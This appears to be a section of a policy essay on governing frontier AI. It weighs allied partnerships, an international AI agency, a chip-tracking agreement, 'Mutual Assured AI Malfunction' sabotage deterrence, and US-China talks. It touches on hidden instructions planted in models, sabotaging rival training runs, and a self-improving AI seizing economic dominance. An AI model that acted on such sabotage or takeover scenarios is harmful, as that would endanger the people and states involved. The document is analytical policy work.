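However, competition might not last. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reports that Altman described to OpenAI's staff a scenario in which one developer's self-improving AI gives it so much economic power that it denies computing power to everyone else. Altman reportedly mentioned this only for completeness. But if the scenario is at all likely, the alternative to a state monopoly could be a private one, and it would then be better for voters to have some say over who runs the monopoly.

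Defenders can also try to build restraints into the project. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the president could order training to stop, but the board would decide whether to resume it. This helps because stopping is usually less dangerous than resuming. But her checkpoints test whether a model is safe to train, use internally or connect to other systems, so they wouldn't necessarily stop a president from giving a safe and obedient model an unlawful order. The board would also need protection from dismissal, since the Trump administration dismissed the entire Cyber Safety Review Board at once.

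A compromise would be for the state to run two projects that check each other. The United States has had two nuclear weapon design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952, and each reviews the other's work. A second AI laboratory could look for hidden instructions in the first one's models and would still be running if a saboteur crippled the first. But a foreign service would have two places to steal from instead of one, and both laboratories would answer to the same president.

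## Arrangements among several states

A frontier project that answered to several governments would be harder for one president to misuse. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes such a project, along with an international inspectorate and an agreement on chips. Other proposals call for dealing with the hostile state directly, through threats or negotiation.

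### An allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies build frontier models together. Members could include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, France and the Netherlands. Companies such as Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would join as partners and share the costs and profits. Belfield would exclude China because he thinks the risk of espionage is too high.

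His closest model is the programme that produced the F-35 fighter, in which allies that paid more received more of the technology and got the aircraft sooner. Governments and companies would jointly acquire the chips for the AI project. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. The allies could object or leave, but Washington would probably make the final decisions, since it wouldn't accept a system in which its allies could outvote it.

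The main reason to join is access to chips. The members would begin with a pilot, in which they would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it went on sale and use them to train one model. If that worked, they would do the same with each new generation, roughly every one or two years. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the project. A company that stayed out could still build smaller models, or wait to buy the project's older chips. It couldn't rely on a stockpile, because chips fall behind within a few years. Nobody would have to ban private frontier training, but a company that wanted to train frontier models would have little choice about joining, so the partnership could come close to a takeover.

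Belfield compares the partnership, private companies and a single national project on seven qualities. He ranks the partnership first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. On security, he ranks a national project first, the partnership second and companies last. He considers the partnership the least feasible of the three.

He considers it more legitimate because several elected governments would share responsibility for a technology that affects everyone. He expects it to be safer because its members make nearly all the advanced chips, which would give it a long lead and time to test its models. China would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since an American president would find it hard to prepare one without the other members noticing.

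These rankings are one author's judgements, and the claim about misuse is weaker than it looks. If Washington makes the decisions, the allies' strongest check is to leave, but the data centres and models would still be in the United States. The allies could stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines, but that would take time to have an effect.

The F-35 is also an awkward model for security, because its plans were stolen through suppliers. An allied project would have more firms and governments to protect. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, the British citizen who passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union, but adds that several of the other spies were American.

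Belfield wrote in 2024, when frontier training seemed likely to become too expensive for all but the largest companies. Anthropic alone has since committed to spending about $450 billion on cloud computing. Sharing costs is therefore a weaker reason for companies to join the project than it seemed then, and the project would depend more on its control of chips.

### What the allies depend on

The allies have their own reason to distrust the present arrangement. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains it using an American order. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some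 trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and foreign users got Fable back on 1 July. Governments and businesses in allied countries had received no warning, and their contracts generally gave them no remedy.

An American ally faces two dangers. A hostile state might steal an American model and use it to attack the ally's hospitals, and an American official might withdraw the model that defends them. Better security at American companies would reduce the first danger, but giving the US government more control over those companies could increase the second.

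Few allies could become independent by building their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

A country can more easily afford to run someone else's model on its own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and essential services. No foreign government could switch such a system off, but it would probably be weaker than the best closed models. In July, British and American government testers tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models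 reached step 28.5. Zhipu's exploit-building model suggests the gap has narrowed since. The American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep their own copies of any weights they have lawfully obtained.

They compare this dependence with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A partnership in which Washington had the last word could leave allies with the same doubt about their access in a crisis.

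Belfield's design could reduce that doubt by sending finished models to licensed organisations in each member country. An ally with its own copy wouldn't suddenly lose access, but each copy would give spies another place to steal the model from. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiated guarantees of access, which need no extra copies. A guarantee might require notice before a withdrawal and published reasons. It would be most useful in ordinary times, because a frightened government might break it.

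### Inspectors and a chip agreement

Belfield's other two proposals copy the nuclear system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards for nuclear material and inspects the places that hold it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts what nuclear exports can go to countries that don't accept those safeguards.

An International AI Agency would likewise set standards for frontier training, check that members followed them and help spread the benefits of AI. It could include RAND's security levels in its standards, so that a developer couldn't avoid the cost of good security by moving to another member country.

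The agency's checks would become more intrusive over time. It would start by comparing what companies publish with what national regulators find. Later it could send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late response might mean that a chip was being used for an undeclared training run, and inspectors would not need to see what it was computing. Finally, they might visit the largest data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. None of these checks would reveal whether a spy had copied a model, so the agency would need to test security separately.

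Under what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large numbers of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Members would have to know where the chips were. Each chip could have its own identity number in a shared register, which could start with reports from just six companies, among them Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and Microsoft. Auditors could then check a random sample. If someone had diverted 1% of a large stock, auditors who looked for 500 chips would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missing.

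A chip could also help prove its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. Other built-in features could stop a chip from working without regular permission, or prevent a training run from starting until several parties had approved it. These features would make smuggled chips less useful, but a state that stole the keys for granting permission might be able to shut down a rival's data centres.

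The chip agreement would make a stolen model less useful for mass services or research, but not for hacking, which needs only a few copies. Belfield also expects China to stay outside the agency, at least at first, so these institutions would mainly coordinate countries that already trust one another.

He accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and that excluded countries might see it as unfair, as many see the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He replies that American export controls already have these effects, whereas the agreement would give an excluded country a way to regain access. This defence is reasonable, but the agency would take a long time to build. The IAEA adopted its model agreement on inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

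### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes an arrangement that wouldn't require a rival state to join anything. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect rivals would therefore try to stop any state that seemed about to build one first.

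The rivals would begin by spying on the project. They could then secretly spoil its training runs, openly attack its power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position because AI projects are easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they want states to explain what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and let rivals verify more of what they are doing.

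In the American case, a private company would own the target. The company couldn't negotiate with Beijing over which training runs China would tolerate, and its commercial decisions might look to Chinese officials like moves by the American government. This is a strong form of the authority problem, because one company could start an international crisis through its choice of schedule. Its shareholders might also have to pay for the damage, since insurers commonly exclude acts of war.

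Deterrence of this kind also conflicts with good security. Rival states would find it hard to sabotage a company at SL5 secretly or to see how far its research had got. They might then strike early, or turn to missiles because hacking no longer worked. But a company that left itself open to Chinese saboteurs would probably be open to Chinese thieves too, because both need access to the same systems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want weights guarded against terrorists and other rogue actors. A company could do that and still be vulnerable to a leading state, but few boards would agree to stay vulnerable for the sake of international stability.

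Critics doubt that rivals could detect a bid for dominance in time. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, this sabotage has to come before the other side succeeds. Satellites can show a data centre but not what runs inside it, and a new training method could bring a large advance without any new buildings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large training run in 20 is a bid for dominance, and that spies recognise 90% of the bids but mistake 5% of ordinary runs for bids. In 1,000 runs they would raise 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so a state that acted on every alarm would attack an ordinary project more than half the time.

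Those attacks could escalate. The United States might treat the bombing of a data centre as an act of war, and a rival that feared the American response might not dare to carry out its threat to bomb one. Secret sabotage is less dangerous, but a victim that mistakes it for an engineering fault won't know it is being warned to stop. The sabotage of Iran's centrifuges didn't start a war, but Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. An AI company could recover faster if it kept copies of its checkpoints elsewhere.

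It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI improves through many small advances, and no single one may seem worth a war. Defenders can answer that nuclear powers have lived with vague thresholds for decades. But everyone would recognise a missile launch, and nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI, which the US government calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods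 of testing advanced models before release, but he didn't say whether the channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese account was vaguer. It said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

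On 20 November Trump added that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. In his speech to the Shenzhen summit, he had rejected any form of global regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. He may see a bargain between two leaders differently, but an international inspectorate looks unlikely while he opposes global regulation. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

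The reported agenda doesn't mention stolen models or sabotage of AI companies, and July's discussion of distillation led to no concrete commitments. Before the summit, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, and nothing announced since has clarified this.

The channel could still help with sabotage. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington could use the channel to explain that the intrusion wasn't an attack, and Beijing could ask about it before retaliating. The channel would be much less useful against theft, because a government that has secretly stolen a model has no reason to report the theft.

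Theft would need a separate promise, and a precedent is the 2015 agreement between President Obama and President Xi that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. It also did not cover espionage for national security, so a Chinese intelligence service could have stolen an American model for military use without breaking it.
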